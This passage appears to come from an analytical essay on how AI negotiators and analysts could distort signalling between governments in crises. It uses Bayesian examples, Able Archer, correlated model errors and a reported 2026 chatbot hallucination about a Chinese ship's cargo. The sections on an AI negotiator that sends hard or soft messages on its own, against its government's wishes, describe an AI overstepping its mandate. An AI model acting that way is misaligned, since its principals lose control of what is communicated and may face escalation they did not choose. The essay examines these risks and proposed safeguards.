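From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union was already looking for signs of a surprise nuclear strike. Under Operation RYAN, which began in 1981, the KGB told its officers abroad to report anything that might precede one, including lights burning late in government offices. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, his colleagues sent such reports because Moscow demanded them, even when they didn't believe an attack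 was coming. Moscow could then treat the reports as confirmation of its fears.

Lights left on late are very weak evidence of a coming attack. Suppose they are on for 90 percent of nights before an attack and 80 percent of ordinary nights. If Moscow thought the chance of an attack was 5 percent, seeing the lights should have raised its estimate to only 5.6 percent.

During Able Archer, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert, and commanders ordered some squadrons to arm with nuclear bombs. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed unusual activity but advised against raising the American alert. If the Americans had raised it, the Soviets might have taken this as further evidence of an attack.

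Historians still disagree about how alarmed the Soviet leaders were. An American intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that they did not really fear an imminent war. In 1990, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board disagreed, and warned that the United States may have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger". But in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles used Warsaw Pact records to argue that the Soviet bloc knew Able Archer was an exercise and was not close to launching a preemptive attack. The alert of the air units doesn't settle the matter, because commanders can take precautions without their leaders expecting war. The episode still illustrates Jervis's problem well, because historians who have many of the documents cannot agree on what Perroots had to judge within days.

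### How an AI in between weakens a signal

Bayes' rule gives the estimate that an observer should hold after seeing new evidence. Suppose 30 percent of opponents are resolved. Resolved opponents send a hard message 90 percent of the time, and unresolved ones 30 percent of the time. After a hard message, the chance that the sender is resolved is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 56 percent.

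Suppose the sender uses an AI negotiator that, in a fifth of cases, sends a hard message whatever its government wants. Resolved senders send hard messages 92 percent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), and unresolved ones 44 percent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3). A hard message now raises the estimate to only 47 percent. The table also shows an AI that makes the opposite error, sending a soft message in a fifth of cases.

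| | Chance that the sender is resolved, after a hard message | After a soft message |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 6% |
| AI sends hard messages on its own in a fifth of cases | 47% | 6% |
| AI sends soft messages on its own in a fifth of cases | 56% | 14% |

Suppose B mobilizes its army whenever it thinks A is more likely than not to be resolved. If B doesn't know about the AI's errors, it still sees a 56 percent chance that A is resolved after a hard message, so it mobilizes every time it receives one. In 100 crises, it mobilizes 58 times instead of 48, and 31 of those mobilizations are against an unresolved opponent, up from 21. If B knows the error rate, it never mobilizes and ignores about 28 genuine warnings. If B is too suspicious and thinks the AI chooses half the messages, a hard message raises its estimate to only 39 percent.

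An AI that is too polite leaves the meaning of hard messages intact but makes soft ones less reassuring, because a soft message is now more than twice as likely to come from a resolved state. A government that tests its negotiator only for unwanted threats would miss this problem.

Some distortions are harmless once B knows about them. If A's system always words messages slightly more firmly than its government would, B can learn to allow for the difference. But B cannot correct random errors, because it doesn't know which messages they affect.

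### Not knowing who chose the words

Diplomats study each other's phrasing closely, but an AI negotiator's phrasing may reflect its government's policy, its mandate or a habit of the model, and readers can't reliably tell which. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman asked 4,600 people whether a person or an AI had written various self-introductions. The participants did little better than guessing. They relied on poor clues, such as first-person pronouns and mentions of family, which they took as signs of a human writer.

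Asking a government to explain what its AI negotiator said may not help. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and AI systems, and lists the difficulty of interpreting these systems among the reasons the two sides might misjudge each other. Two governments could face the same difficulty. If A's engineers cannot explain why their system called an offer "insulting", A's foreign minister cannot explain it to B.

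Inconsistent output, which Jensen and colleagues found to be common, increases the risk of misreading. If A's system sounds threatening on Monday and friendly on Tuesday, B may suspect a power struggle in A's cabinet. Making the model's output less random would help only partly. In a 2024 study of simulated military crises, Aryan Shrivastava, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter a model's answers more than this randomness did.

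### Two governments with the same model

If A and B use the same model, they may understand each other's messages more easily, because the same model writes and reads them. But they may also make the same mistakes about events that neither of them caused. Suppose two ships collide at night, and a model has a 10 percent chance of wrongly calling such a collision deliberate. If A and B use different models whose errors are independent, both will make this mistake 1 percent of the time. If they use the same model and it gives them the same answer, both will make it 10 percent of the time. When both make the mistake, each side prepares for an attack and takes the other's preparations as proof that one is coming.

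Models from different suppliers don't necessarily make independent errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

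A government may also misread an opponent by counting an ally's agreement as extra evidence when both consulted the same model. Suppose B thinks there is an even chance that A's troop movements are hostile, and consults a model that judges such movements correctly 80 percent of the time. If the model calls them hostile, B's estimate should rise to 80 percent. If an ally's independent and equally accurate model agrees, it should rise to 94 percent. But if the ally ran the same model, B's estimate should stay at 80 percent, because B has learned nothing new.

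### Trusting a machine's reading too much

In the spring of 2026, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report written with the help of AI. According to TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*, which summarizes a CNN investigation, an analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly replied that the ship carried materials for a nuclear weapons program, and the analyst then used AI to write the report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and military planes were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and learned how the analyst had produced it.

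The account rests on anonymous sources, and nobody has said publicly what was on the ship. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, emphasizes that humans directly supervised the system throughout. That supervision worked, but only after the planes had taken off. The second use of AI may have made the chatbot's error harder to notice, because the error reached commanders as an ordinary intelligence report.

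Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on automated systems more than they should. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested it on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and describing the adviser as highly competent also affected the results.

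If the same pattern holds among diplomats, a foreign ministry that gives thousands of them a short AI course could make some of them overconfident. But the survey compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. Identifying an aircraft also has a correct answer that people can check, whereas an opponent's intentions may never become clear.

Experienced operators can also rely too much on a machine. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot air defense system's failure to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones contributed to three deaths. The military's established practice was to leave the system on its automated settings.

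According to the 1990 review, the KGB used a computer program in Operation RYAN that weighed some 40,000 pieces of data and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45 percent, well below the 60 percent that the KGB considered safe. People had chosen the data and the weights, so the figure could easily have reflected their own fears.

### No time to check

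Officials discovered the error about the Chinese ship because they had time to recheck the report. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, describe a wargame set in a future Asia where the United States, China and their allies have many autonomous weapons. The speed of these systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also signaled resolve through how much autonomy they gave their weapons. The researchers warned that machines may be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A single wargame can show how unintended escalation might happen, but not how likely it is.

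AI could leave officials less time to think, even though negotiations are slower than missile defense. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. American analysts already face pressure to use AI to produce reports faster, according to TechSpot. If A's negotiator answers within seconds, B's officials may also feel pressure to reply before checking what the message means.

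### What AI could make clearer

By the same arithmetic, AI can also reduce the risk of misreading. Suppose unresolved governments send hard messages 30 percent of the time, partly because tired officials choose words carelessly. An AI system could compare each draft with the ministry's past statements and point out, for example, that the ministry has used "unacceptable" only before taking military action. If such checks cut the rate from 30 to 15 percent, a hard message would raise the estimate to 72 percent instead of 56.

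AI could also improve translation. In 1956 Khrushchev told Western ambassadors "We will bury you", and many in the West heard a threat of war. He later said he meant that communism would outlast capitalism. A translation system could have listed both readings and noted which was more common in Russian. Most foreign ministries have good interpreters, so the system would probably be most useful at night, in less common languages, or when there are too many documents for people to translate.

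More precise translation can also make a dispute harder to settle. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, the United States wrote that it was "very sorry" about the Chinese pilot's death and about the American plane landing without permission. Chinese officials translated this with a phrase that sounded like a formal apology, while American officials insisted they had not apologized. China then released the American crew. An AI negotiator that insisted on one agreed translation could have prevented that settlement.

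An AI adviser could counter people's tendency to see what they expect by offering other explanations for an opponent's behavior. For the lights in London, it might have mentioned cleaners, a budget deadline or a long meeting, and suggested checking how often the lights were on in a normal week. There is some evidence that such help improves judgment. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people forecast events. Those who could consult a language model were about a quarter more accurate than those who used a weaker one that gave no forecasts. A version designed to give overconfident advice helped about as much as one designed to give good advice, so the benefit may have come from discussing the question. But the questions did not involve judging a hostile government's intentions, and the models in Payne's games sometimes failed to predict an opponent's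 nuclear strike.

AI negotiators may be most useful for quick clarification. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty*. The United States sent aircraft toward it, and President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain that they were only going to investigate. Without that message, the Soviets might have thought the Americans were joining the war. An AI negotiator could answer questions about a state's actions at any hour, in either side's language, and could handle hundreds of smaller questions, such as whether "launchers" includes those on submarines. But it would have to answer from approved text, since an improvised clarification could create another misunderstanding.

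### Labels and human confirmation

If B can't tell which messages the government chose, A could label them. In the earlier example, the AI chooses a fifth of the messages by itself. If the labels were honest, B would ignore those messages and keep its estimate at 30 percent, while a hard message from the government would raise the estimate to 56 percent, as before. B still wouldn't know what the government would have said in the cases where the AI chose.

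A label on a message has to show who decided on the content. "Written with AI" would not be enough, because officials already use AI to draft messages that they read and approve. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

Labeling messages as AI-written may also reduce trust in them. In a 2019 study, Jakesch and colleagues showed participants profiles of Airbnb hosts. When participants believed that AI had written some profiles and humans the others, they trusted hosts less if they suspected AI had written the profile. They showed no such distrust when told that AI had written all of them. A foreign ministry that labels only some of its messages as AI-written might therefore make those messages seem less sincere, even if the government fully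 endorses them.

A government might also label a message falsely. If it lacks resolve but wants to look tough, it would like B to believe that its president personally approved a threat. The president's signature would make it harder for the government to blame the AI later, but the president could still be bluffing.

Human confirmation is most useful for messages that would be dangerous if wrong, such as threats, deadlines and accusations. A minister might read three messages a day carefully, but she may stop reading them if she has to approve 200. Before the receiving government acts on a machine's interpretation, an official should read the original message and, if there is time, ask the other side whether the interpretation is correct. The two governments could also agree on a minimum time before either has to answer a threat, so that a fast AI negotiator does not force the other side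 to hurry.

### The US-Chinese channel for AI incidents

The United States and China are setting up a direct line for warning each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the idea to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. The two countries held their first dialogue on AI during that round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Wu (2026), in the Associated Press article *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit later that week to create the line and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

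The two governments use different names for what the channel covers. In the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House refers to "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese government refers to "AI incidents". The terms are supposed to mean the same thing, but an official who took "super intelligence" literally might not report a mistake by an ordinary chatbot, like the one that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo.

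Bessent said on 10 November that the US-China AI dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but Trump said they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

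The next round of the AI dialogue was due in November. A commentary by Gilad Abiri (2026), published in the Chinese outlet Caixin on November 24, had a caption that still described the round as scheduled for that month. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the round took place or that the channel is working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne.

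Staffing matters because a government can receive a warning and still not pass it to the people who need it. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket that Russian radar crews took for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated his nuclear briefcase. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crews.

The other side also has to believe the warning. Suppose A's AI negotiator sends B an ultimatum, and B thinks there is a 70 percent chance that it was a mistake. If A would always report a real mistake, but would also falsely report one after 80 percent of deliberate threats that went badly, its report should raise B's estimate only to 74 percent. Now suppose the rules require A to report a mistake within an hour and include the system's logs. If A could meet this standard after half of its real mistakes but could fake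 it after only 5 percent of deliberate threats, a report that met it would raise B's estimate to 96 percent. A could also make its reports more believable by using the channel to report embarrassing mistakes that B had not noticed.
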